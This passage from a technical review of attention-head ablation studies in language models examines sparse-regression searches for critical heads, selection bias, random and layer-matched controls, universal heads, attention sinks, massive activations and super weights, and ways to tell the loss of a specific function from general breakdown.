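Here $b$ approximates the intact model's accuracy, $\beta_h$ is the change caused by removing head $h$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. With 100 runs and 1,024 heads there are far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. The Lasso, a standard form of sparse regression, picks one by charging a price for every nonzero coefficient:

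$$\min_{b,\,\beta}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_{h} s_{ih}\beta_h\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{h} |\beta_h|,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs and $\lambda$ sets the price. The five heads with the most negative coefficients become the candidates.

For the mathematics search in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs that each removed 2% of the heads (about 20). They spread the removals evenly, a design they call stratified, so each head was removed about twice. If they had decided each removal by an independent random draw, about 13% of the heads would never have been removed.

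Two runs per head is very little data. In a separate control experiment, removing five random heads changed mathematics accuracy with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, so the other heads in a group of 20 might add variation of roughly 12 points. A 28-point drop from removing one head will be noticeable despite this variation, but a five-point drop probably won't be. Removing fewer heads per run would reduce the variation, but covering the whole model would then take more runs.

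The regression makes two assumptions. One is additivity, meaning that removing two heads together lowers the score by the sum of the drops from removing each alone. This often fails in real models. *ProxySPEX* (2025) relaxes the assumption by fitting decision trees, which can represent combinations of heads. On history questions in Llama 3.1 8B, it chose heads to delete within groups of three layers, and the pruned models scored higher than those pruned with the Lasso or with the best of 5,000 random selections. Bair and colleagues found interactions unnecessary for their purpose. With 300 evaluations over the whole model, their method found five heads whose removal lowered the mathematics score by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 points for ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over three layers. This comparison used a reduced version of ProxySPEX, since the original experiments used 5,000 evaluations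 for each group of layers.

The method also assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads have sizeable effects. Sparsity makes the method efficient, because the number of measurements required grows with the number of important heads but only logarithmically with the total number of heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this assumption for mathematics. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, froze the model's weights, and tuned all the gates together to improve the model's predictions. In one version they also applied a slight pressure to close the gates. On worked mathematics solutions, 25.3% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 260, had gates that stayed mostly open under that pressure in all ten repetitions, and 75.0% did in at least one. On syntax tasks the figures were 1.4% and 68.5%.

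These numbers suggest that far more than five heads contribute to mathematics, but they are compatible with a finding that few heads cause large losses when removed. As gates close, the remaining heads lose their backups, so a gate may stay open for a head that the intact model could do without. The Lasso can't determine how many heads contribute, because selecting the top five coefficients gives five heads whether or not the true effects are sparse.

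### Five heads and a mathematics test

The drop from 78.5% to 30.1% in Llama 3.1 8B came from one run of the search on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. Removing only the top-ranked head lowered accuracy to 50.4%, more than half of the total drop of 48.4 points. Removing two heads gave 47.8%, three gave 44.7% and four gave 38.9%. The second to fifth heads therefore lowered accuracy by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points in turn. The losses in this run had not levelled off by the fifth head, although Bair and colleagues describe diminishing returns as they remove more heads.

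Over three random seeds, removing five heads lowered the score by an average of 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. (An appendix describes the same figure as an average over four seeds.) The average score on four general benchmarks of common sense, reading and knowledge fell by only 1.0 point. Mean ablation of the same heads lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points.

Bair and colleagues applied the same method to writing short Python programs (the MBPP benchmark), swearing when asked, and finding rhymes. The table shows the drop in performance after removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B. The drop is the percentage reduction in the number of swear words for swearing, and is in percentage points for the other tasks.

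| Search | Evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| One at a time | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Random groups, independent draws | 100–400 | 39.5 | 9.4 | 85.4 | 28.3 |
| Random groups, stratified, one run | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |
| Random groups, stratified, three-seed average | 100–200 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |

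Greedy search caused the largest drops on every task, but it took up to 51 times as much computation as the stratified method. When the search targeted heads that hold hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, removing five heads lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. The large drops on other tasks are more credible because the procedure doesn't produce them for every ability.

The mathematics heads also matter beyond the benchmark used to find them. Removing the five GSM8K heads lowered the score on a test of plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and removing five heads found with the arithmetic test lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. GSM8K requires a written solution, while the arithmetic test compares the probabilities of given answers, so a head that only helped to write long solutions would be unlikely to affect both so strongly. Removing the code heads lowered the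 score on HumanEval, a second programming benchmark, by 15.9 points.

The choice of heads varied more between searches than the size of the drop did. Bair and colleagues took the top five from the one-at-a-time search as a reference and checked how many the stratified search recovered. With 100 evaluations it found a third of them on average, and with 300 it found 53%. They explain that most of the drop comes from only two heads, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16. Removing just these two caused a 35-point drop. The published lists support this explanation. Both heads appear in the top five of all four mathematics searches, while for code, swearing and rhyming exactly one head appears in all four.

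For some abilities, then, removing five heads is unnecessary. Removing the top swearing head eliminated 81.8% of the swear words. Removing four heads eliminated 95.3%, but removing five eliminated only 85.4%. The evidence better supports a critical role for one or two heads per ability than for all five.

### How selection affects the numbers

In a summary for general readers, Bair and colleagues write that five heads can be "responsible for a model's ability to do math". The ablation supports only the narrower claim that removing these heads greatly lowers the model's scores on two mathematics tests. Even that claim depends on how the researchers chose the heads and which results they reported.

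They chose the number of runs and the share of heads removed per run separately for each model and task. They tried several settings on a small sample of the data and kept the one whose five heads caused the largest drop when removed. This favours settings whose measured drop was large by chance. Suppose the true drop was 40 points for each of nine settings, and chance moved each measurement by about seven points. The largest of the nine measured drops would be about 50 points on average.

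Searching for the most damaging set of heads is still legitimate if the claim is that such a set exists and the final measurement uses new examples. Bair and colleagues made their final measurements on full datasets that included the examples used in the search. This matters little for GSM8K, where the search sample of 100 problems was a small part of the test. The overlap matters more for rhyming, where the search used 50 of the 113 prompts, and for swearing, where it used six of the 12.

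The choice of which run to show has a similar effect. In the table above, the stratified method's single run outperforms the one-at-a-time search on mathematics, by 48.4 to 47.9, but the method's three-seed average is 40.6, well below both figures. The single run also exceeds the average on the other three tasks, by 16 points on rhyming. The comparison is therefore too favourable to the stratified method, although the basic finding of a large loss still holds.

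A filter affects selectivity more directly. The search sometimes returned universal heads, whose removal harms many tasks at once, and Bair and colleagues excluded these before reporting results for task-specific heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either of two excluded heads alone lowered the GSM8K score by about 77 points, more than removing the five mathematics heads together. So the heads whose removal most damages mathematics are not specific to mathematics. Excluding them is reasonable when the goal is to find task-specific heads, but it means that a small loss on general benchmarks is partly a result of the selection rule. A fairer test of selectivity would use one group of tasks to filter the heads and a different group to measure the side effects.

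### What random heads can show

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Removing the top mathematics head alone lowered it by more than four times as much. On the four general benchmarks, removing random heads lowered scores by 1.1 points on average, almost exactly as much as removing the mathematics heads. For code the gap was narrower, with a drop of 1.2 points for random heads and 11.7 for chosen ones. Bair and colleagues report no random control for swearing or rhyming, or for any of their other five models.

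This control favours the chosen heads in one respect, because they were selected by a search and the random heads were not. One correction is to compare them with the most damaging of many random sets. If the losses from random sets follow a bell curve, removing the most damaging of 100 sets would lower the GSM8K score by about 20 points, half the average loss for the chosen heads. The true figure could be higher, since a random set might include one of the two critical heads. Even so, luck in choosing among random sets is unlikely to explain the whole mathematics result.

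In the stratified search, all five mathematics heads were in layers 12 to 16, while the random heads came from the whole model. If heads in the middle layers generally matter more for mathematics, part of the difference in damage between the chosen and random heads is due to their layers, and removing other heads from the same layers might do similar damage. A layer-matched control tests this by removing a random head from the same layer in place of each chosen head.

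In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four heads from the first layer of a small model lowered accuracy on the test task from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer, as a control, gave an accuracy of 84.7%. Both removals made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by similar amounts, so the control heads were not simply inactive.

In another case, a same-layer control cast doubt on whether the selected heads mattered more than others in their layers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a search for heads that make vision-language models name a word written on an image instead of the object in it. In one experiment, removing random heads from the same layers gave nearly the same accuracy as removing the selected heads on the easy and medium tests, within five answers out of 3,166.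 Removing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers on the hard test, but even that advantage is uncertain because each test used only one random draw. The paper doesn't claim that its selection beats random heads in these models.

Layer matching is difficult when the chosen set is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that replacing 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B with their averages destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain on repeated text. Replacing an equally large random set of the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%, while replacing a layer-matched set destroyed 90.5%. The chosen set included more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so the layer-matched set had to include 222 of the same heads. The 90.5% figure may therefore reflect the importance of those layers or just the overlap. A set of five heads avoids this problem because each layer has enough other heads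 to choose from.

Heads in the same layer can differ in other ways that affect the damage. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head from Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as removing heads with outputs of similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with output matrices of similar size. The same head can seem special or almost ordinary depending on the controls, so researchers have to decide before they see the results which differences to rule out.

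### Do larger models localise more?

In Bair and colleagues' results, the drop from removing five heads doesn't increase steadily with model size, although they conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly because their drops are larger. Each cell below gives the average drop in score from removing five heads, followed by the intact model's score. Swearing is scored relative to the intact model, which is set to 100.

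| Model | Heads | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 of 32.9 | 6.9 of 32.2 | 73.0 of 100 | 32.7 of 41.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 of 65.7 | 10.4 of 46.2 | 36.0 of 100 | 20.1 of 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 of 78.5 | 11.7 of 58.4 | 80.0 of 100 | 18.3 of 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 of 63.5 | 49.0 of 53.6 | 21.8 of 100 | 17.4 of 29.2 |
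| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 of 82.6 | 34.9 of 37.6 | 61.2 of 100 | 27.7 of 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 of 45.8 | 36.0 of 36.0 | 32.6 of 100 | 30.1 of 56.6 |

Across two model families and four tasks, the loss rises with every increase in model size in only two of the eight combinations, code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. In Llama, the rhyming loss falls as size increases. Absolute losses are also hard to compare, because a model that starts at 33% can't lose 40 points. As a share of the intact score, the mathematics loss in Llama falls with size, from 69% to 62% to 52%. Many of the swearing results vary too much to rank, with standard deviations of up to 30 points.

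Five heads make up about 1% of the heads in the smallest models but only 0.26% in the largest, so equal damage would mean stronger localisation in the larger model. However, Qwen's 14B model lost much less in mathematics than the 7B model. Multiple-choice knowledge tests also provide evidence against stronger localisation in larger models. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one head lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 60.4% to 23.7%, roughly the level of guessing. Bair and colleagues found no comparable head in the 8B model.

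The transfer between mathematics tests provides better support for the claim. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered arithmetic scores by 2.0 points in the 1B Llama model, 53.6 in the 3B model and 60.2 in the 8B model. Heads used for mathematics across formats may therefore appear only in models above a certain size. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from only three models in one family.

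### A checklist for the search and its controls

- Set aside test data before the search begins. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used half of its 200 copying examples to choose five heads in GPT-2 small and the other half to measure their effects. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). On the new examples, removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The experiment tested the heads singly, so a claim about removing all five together would need its own measurement.

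- Draw many control sets, some from the whole model and some from the same layers as the chosen heads. In that study, the average effect was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be: a chosen set that beats all of 20 controls has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 draws for most of its comparisons and 250 for two of them, which lowers the smallest possible value to 0.004. It also matched some controls by how much attention the heads pay to images. One chosen set beat all of those controls but not all of the ones matched by layer alone, so a control with more matching criteria is not always harder to beat.

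- Repeat the whole search with several seeds, and report which heads recur as well as the average drop. Repeating only the final measurement hides the instability of the search. A repeat can also weaken a claim about selectivity. In the GPT-2 experiment, the chosen heads harmed copying more than arithmetic, and the advantage over random heads was suggestive (p = 0.078). With 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank and the p-value rose to 0.274.

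- Plot the damage against the number of heads removed, for both chosen and random heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does this for every number from zero to half of a model's heads, with five random selections at each step. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) continues until no heads remain. At that point every order of removal must give the same score, which provides a useful check on the code. Its random curves come from five fixed orderings, so a critical head that comes early in one of them affects the rest of that curve. A single result for five heads can't show whether the damage came from the first head or built up gradually.

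- Choose measures that can register both partial losses and malformed answers. GPT-2 small gets none of the arithmetic problems right even when intact, so its accuracy can't fall, but the probability it gives to the right answers can. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which studies the reasoning steps of language models, avoids both extremes by using problems that the intact model solves between 10% and 90% of the time. For written answers, researchers should also record missing final answers, broken code and repeated text, and read a sample of the outputs. The Qwen scores show why. On GSM8K the intact 14B model scored 45.8%, well below the 3B model's 63.5%, which suggests that the scoring program rejected some correct answers because of their format. Removing five heads then lowered the 14B model's code score to exactly zero in every run. It may have lost the ability to program, or it may have stopped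 presenting its programs in a form that the scorer could read.

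## Telling the loss of one function from general breakdown

A model that repeats one sentence until it reaches its length limit will fail a mathematics test, even if the parts that do mathematics still work. A large drop on the target task may therefore mean only that the ablation damaged something the model needs for any useful output. The best examples of broad damage are the universal heads, which Bair and colleagues excluded from their results for task-specific heads.

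### Universal heads

Of the three universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B, head 29 in layer 1 does the most damage when removed. (Numbering starts at zero, so this is the second layer.) Setting its output to zero lowers the GSM8K score by 77.3 points and the MMLU score by 44.8, but barely changes the scores for swearing and rhyming. The table gives the scores after removing each of the three heads separately.

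| Test | Intact | Without head 31, layer 0 | Without head 29, layer 1 | Without head 31, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.5 | 69.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Plain arithmetic | 85.3 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (programs) | 58.4 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 79.3 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 84.1 | 71.7 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
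| ARC Challenge (school science) | 55.2 | 51.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 68.0 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 67.8 |
| Swearing (intact = 100) | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Without head 29, the model scores about as well as guessing on four-option tests and gives every option an extremely low probability. It does worse when it has to write an answer. On GSM8K, it often repeats one sentence of its reasoning. For every MBPP problem, it returns a function that checks whether a number is prime, and on HumanEval it prints a string of backticks.

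Bair and colleagues infer from these failures that universal heads perform core computations for understanding and producing language. But the heads could instead be support components. Head 29, for example, might compute nothing about language and only write a steady vector that later layers need to work normally. Removing it would make the text incoherent in either case. Mean ablation would help distinguish the two explanations, but Bair and colleagues report it only for the five mathematics heads.

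The label "universal" also covers heads whose removal has different effects. Removing head 31 in layer 1 destroys arithmetic as thoroughly as removing head 29 does, but lowers MMLU by only 0.2 points. Removing head 31 in layer 0 lowers HumanEval to zero but plain arithmetic by only 2.6 points. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the one universal head lowers the code average by 44.5 points but the average on general benchmarks by only 1.9, so the label fits it poorly. In the Llama models, these heads are among the last few in the first two layers. The order of heads within a layer doesn't affect the computation, so this shared position more likely reflects some relation between the models' weights than a rule about transformers.

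It is not known why swearing and rhyming survive the loss of head 29. Three explanations seem possible, but none has been tested. The scoring may hide the damage, since the swearing score only counts profanities and a model that repeats one swear word could score well. The answers may be short enough to finish before repetition sets in. Or head 29 may matter only for some kinds of prompt, in which case the model is less broken than it appears from its other scores. Reading the swearing and rhyming outputs would probably show which explanation is right. The swearing score is unreliable in any case, since removing a different head from Llama 3.2 3B raised it by 39.8%.

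### Attention sinks

The idea that universal heads support the rest of the model comes partly from research on attention sinks. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it must attend to something even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In most large language models, much of this spare attention goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. The first token usually has a very small value vector in heads that attend to it heavily, so these heads copy almost nothing from it.

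Suppose a head compares the current token with 100 positions. The first position has a matching score of 8 and the other 99 have scores of 0. The first token then receives

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 99} \approx 0.97$$

of the attention. If its value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1, the head's average has a length of at most 0.08. The head is effectively switched off.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head in this state dormant. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. After most tokens, the next token was drawn from fixed probabilities. After three "trigger" tokens, the model had to copy the token before the trigger. The trained head attended to the first position on ordinary tokens and to the preceding token on triggers. When the researchers zeroed the attention layer, copying became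 worse than random guessing, while the other predictions were unaffected.

The same happens in full-sized models. In Llama 2 7B, head 25 in layer 16 is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. An experimenter who tested its removal only on Wikipedia articles would probably conclude that the model doesn't need it.

Sinks form through a feedback loop in training. When the first token's value vector is small, attending to it does little harm, so training raises its matching score. The extra attention then pushes its value vector closer to a small constant. In a simplified version of the artificial task, Guo and colleagues prove that the score grows with training time $t$ as

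$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + r(t),$$

where $r(t)$ stays bounded. Replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that lets every weight be zero, prevented sinks from forming in this task.

When removing a single head wrecks a model, the very large vector that most models build at the sink token is a more likely explanation than the sink by itself. A head that always attends to the sink adds very little, so it should be easy to remove.

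### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The large values varied little between texts and always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

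Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how these values arise and persist. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP layer amplifies any token whose normalised vector $\tilde h$ points in a particular direction $s$. Its output in an affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

with a very large $\lambda_k$. Few tokens point in that direction, so few are amplified. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they all become large together. Later layers add much smaller amounts to these coordinates, and the large values persist until one of the last layers cancels them by writing values of the opposite sign.

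In between, normalisation turns the large values into a nearly constant signal. In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and the two largest values average about 2,557 and −1,507. Normalisation divides each value by the length of the vector and multiplies it by 64, the square root of the number of coordinates. The two large values become about 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. In a vector made up only of such typical values, 0.2 would become 1. The token's original meaning is almost lost, so later attention layers compute nearly the same key and value vectors for it in every text. A head can then learn queries that match this fixed key, which produces a sink.

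Sun and colleagues (2024) split a head's output at position $t$ into the part that comes from the sink tokens $C$ and the part that comes from all the others:

$$\sum_{i \in C} \alpha_{t,i}\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin C} \alpha_{t,i}\,v_i.$$

In Llama 2 7B, the first sum was nearly identical at every position, so it acts as a bias, a constant that the layer adds regardless of the input. This differs slightly from Guo and colleagues' account, in which a dormant head contributes almost nothing, but in both, the sink's contribution carries little information about the text.

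### What happens when massive activations disappear

To test whether the model needs these values, Sun and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity on ordinary text. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

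A model that always hesitates between five equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

When Sun and colleagues set at most four massive values in Llama 2 7B to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity (the calculation overflowed). Accuracy across five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. When they instead replaced the massive values with their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model depended on the values being present but not on their varying with the text, as expected of a support component that supplies a constant.

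They also tested whether a model would still develop massive activations if it had another source of constants. They gave each head in GPT-2 an extra key and value that were learned in training and didn't depend on the text, as if every text had one more token to attend to. This model performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and never developed massive activations. A version with an extra sink token at the start of the text still developed them.

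Later work has narrowed these conclusions. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zero and mean replacements in a wider range of models. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
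| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean was nearly harmless in every model, but setting them to zero ranged from harmless to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear property that predicts which models collapse. Models in which these activations rise suddenly in the first layers and then stay flat tended to degrade more, with exceptions. One model, OLMo 2 7B, had no massive activations under the same definition.

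Adding the extra key and value did not remove massive activations in every model either. In a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Owen and colleagues removed massive activations from that model by replacing its normalisation layers, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens. Attention sinks can therefore exist without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reaches the same conclusion and reports that suitable choices of architecture and training can suppress either one without harming language modelling.

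Together these results show that a trained model can depend completely on something that language modelling does not require. Llama 3.2 1B fails without its massive activations because its later layers came to depend on them during training, while a model trained under different conditions can work without them. Similarly, even if a model produces nonsense without a universal head such as head 29, other models may produce coherent text with no comparable head.

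### Do universal heads create the sink?

Bair and colleagues found that one of the universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B, head 31 in layer 0, attends overwhelmingly to the first token. They suggest that it may help to form attention sinks, but say the idea needs deeper analysis. If they are right, removing the head might do broad damage by depriving later layers of their sink.

Guo and colleagues had already studied the same head in the base version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions, and found that it was the clearest attention sink in layer 0. This sink can't depend on massive activations, because they form in later layers. It arises because the queries of ordinary tokens match the key of the first token and hardly any other.

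To find what creates the large vector at the first token, Guo and colleagues set the output of various parts of the model to zero and measured the size of the vector in layer 24. When they removed attention and MLP parts separately, the large vector disappeared only if they removed the MLP of layer 0 or layer 1. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted only the first MLP's output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. This reduced the vector there from at least 100 times the length of other tokens' vectors to at most twice their length. The share of heads that gave the first token an average of at least 30% of their attention fell from between 85% and 100% to zero.

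A simpler reason to doubt that head 31 builds the large vector is that a head at the first position can attend only to that position. Whatever its attention scores, it writes the first token's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. Guo and colleagues found that this product is close to zero for head 31, so removing the head changes almost nothing where the large vector forms.

The pattern of damage also suggests that removing head 31 from the 8B model did not destroy the support that massive activations provide. Zeroing those activations in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B made the models almost useless at predicting text, whereas removing head 31 lowered scores by only 2.6 points on arithmetic and 4.4 on MMLU.

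None of this evidence is conclusive. Guo and colleagues tested the base model on a single short phrase, while Bair and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions. Guo and colleagues also removed whole attention or MLP parts, and measured the size of a vector rather than the model's performance. Head 31 might still affect sinks by altering the queries of later tokens. But the only evidence so far that it helps create them is where it attends, and many dormant heads attend to the same place.

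Head 29 in layer 1 is a better candidate for a head that supports the sink, because removing it causes much broader damage. It could contribute a constant at the first token that the MLP in layer 1 then amplifies. But Guo and colleagues' ablations identified no attention part as necessary for the large vector. The model also keeps rhyming normally without head 29, which would be unlikely if it had lost its massive activations. To test the idea directly, an experimenter could zero head 29, run a few hundred texts, and record the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives in each later layer. If both stay normal, removing the head causes damage in some other way.

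### Collapse from a single weight

The smallest removal known to break a language model is a single number in a weight matrix, called a super weight. Most known super weights are in the last matrix of an MLP, and researchers have traced massive activations back to them. This fits *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which finds unusually large entries in that matrix for the coordinates that become massive.

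In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment in ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the weights at positions that earlier researchers had published, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663, and accuracy on an easy science test fell from about 61% to 27%, close to guessing. In the other five models, they zeroed the weights with the largest values, which had no measurable effect.

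Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every model collapses when it loses its super weights. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because they chose the weights differently in the five unharmed models than in the others. A large weight does little if it multiplies a small input, so those five models may have super weights that the search missed.

Owen and colleagues tested close matches to three of the unharmed models. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, setting the massive activations to zero was catastrophic. Those two models clearly have a fragile point, so either the search by size missed the responsible weights or the function is spread across several weights. In Gemma 2 9B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, so the lack of harm in that model more likely reflects real robustness.

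A second experiment shows that training a model's critical weights is not necessarily a good way to change what it can do. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B, which they treated as super weights, on the science questions. Accuracy fell to about 25%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same MLP matrices, accuracy rose to 64.18%, from 60.65% before training. If the model's knowledge of science had been stored in its most important weights, training them should have been at least as effective as training random ones.

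Image models can be equally fragile. Sun and colleagues set the two largest activations in CLIP ViT-L, which matches images with text, to zero in the layer where they appear. The model's accuracy at recognising objects dropped significantly, but replacing the two values with their averages made almost no difference. The drop does not show that those two activations contain the ability to recognise objects.

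The number of parts that must be removed to cause a collapse is a poor guide to where a function is located. OLMo-1B collapsed when its published super weights were removed, and Llama 2 7B collapsed when at most four activations were removed, but removing all of OPT-6.7B's massive activations did not change its perplexity. All three models can write fluent text, but they differ in how much they rely on a single source for something that every computation uses. It remains unclear what makes a model fragile in this way, and whether universal heads are part of the same mechanism.

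### Signs of general breakdown

Perplexity on ordinary text is the quickest check. If removing some heads halves a mathematics score and leaves perplexity almost unchanged, the model can still process language. If perplexity rises by a factor of ten, a low mathematics score is only weak evidence that the model lost mathematical ability in particular. Multiple-choice accuracy is not a substitute, because picking the most probable of four given answers requires much less of a model than writing one. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, compared with 73.3% before.

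Perplexity can also miss damage. Few tokens in ordinary text require arithmetic, so a model could lose the ability completely with almost no change in perplexity. A normal perplexity rules out general breakdown, but it doesn't show that the damage is confined to the target task.

Repetition is the most visible sign of general breakdown, and the experimenter can measure it as the share of five-word sequences in an answer that have already appeared in that answer. This share should be compared with the share in the intact model's wrong answers, because a model may also start to repeat itself when a problem is too hard. Identical answers to different questions, such as the prime-number function, are stronger evidence because they show that the output no longer depends on the question.

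Unrelated tasks help distinguish the loss of one function from general breakdown only if they differ in format as well as subject. Removing head 14 in layer 0 of Llama 3.2 3B reduced the model to guessing on MMLU and on three tests of hazardous knowledge. The four tests cover subjects from history to chemistry but share a similar multiple-choice structure, and Bair and colleagues suggest that the head serves this format. The GSM8K score fell by only 1.3 points and the HellaSwag score by 1.5. Without these two results, the four failures could be mistaken for a general breakdown. A useful set of unrelated tasks would include questions answered with a letter, questions where the model compares full sentences, and open-ended writing.

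Recovery under mean replacement is the most informative sign, because it concerns the cause of the damage as well as its extent. If $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ are the losses under the two replacements, the share recovered is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{mean}}}{\Delta_{\text{zero}}}.$$

Setting the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero lowered accuracy by 32.20 points, while setting them to their mean lowered it by only 0.01 points, so $R$ is above 99.9%. For the five mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, so $R$ is about 11%. The mathematics heads therefore matter mainly because their output changes with the input.

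The average must come from the right token positions. Suppose the value in one coordinate is 2,557 at the first token and close to zero at the other 4,095. The average over all positions is about 0.6, so inserting it at the first token is almost the same as inserting zero. An experimenter who pools positions would see no recovery and might conclude that the model needed information from the component. Owen and colleagues avoid this by computing one average for the first token and another for later tokens.

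The signs do not always agree, and for most published ablations some of them are missing. The table applies them to four cases.

| What was removed | Main loss | Other tasks | Recovery with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 points on GSM8K | General benchmarks down 1.0 point on average | About 11% |
| Head 14 in layer 0, Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 points on MMLU | Similar multiple-choice tests at the level of guessing, most others nearly unchanged | Not reported |
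| Head 29 in layer 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 points on GSM8K | Nearly all fail, except swearing and rhyming | Not reported |
| Massive activations, Llama 2 7B | 32.2 points on five tests | Perplexity overflows | Over 99.9% |

Removing the mathematics heads seems to cause a specific loss, while removing the massive activations seems to take away a constant that the model depends on. Head 14 probably helps the model handle a particular format. Removing head 29 produces most signs of general breakdown, but without mean ablation it is impossible to tell whether the model depends on a constant from that head or on information about the text.

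An ablation that breaks the whole model can hide a specific loss, because every score is already near its minimum. To avoid this, researchers can multiply the head's output by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 before trying zero. If the target score falls well before perplexity rises, the head is probably connected to the target task in particular. If both get worse together, the experiment gives no evidence of a specific role.

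## Checking whether other heads overlap, compensate or compete

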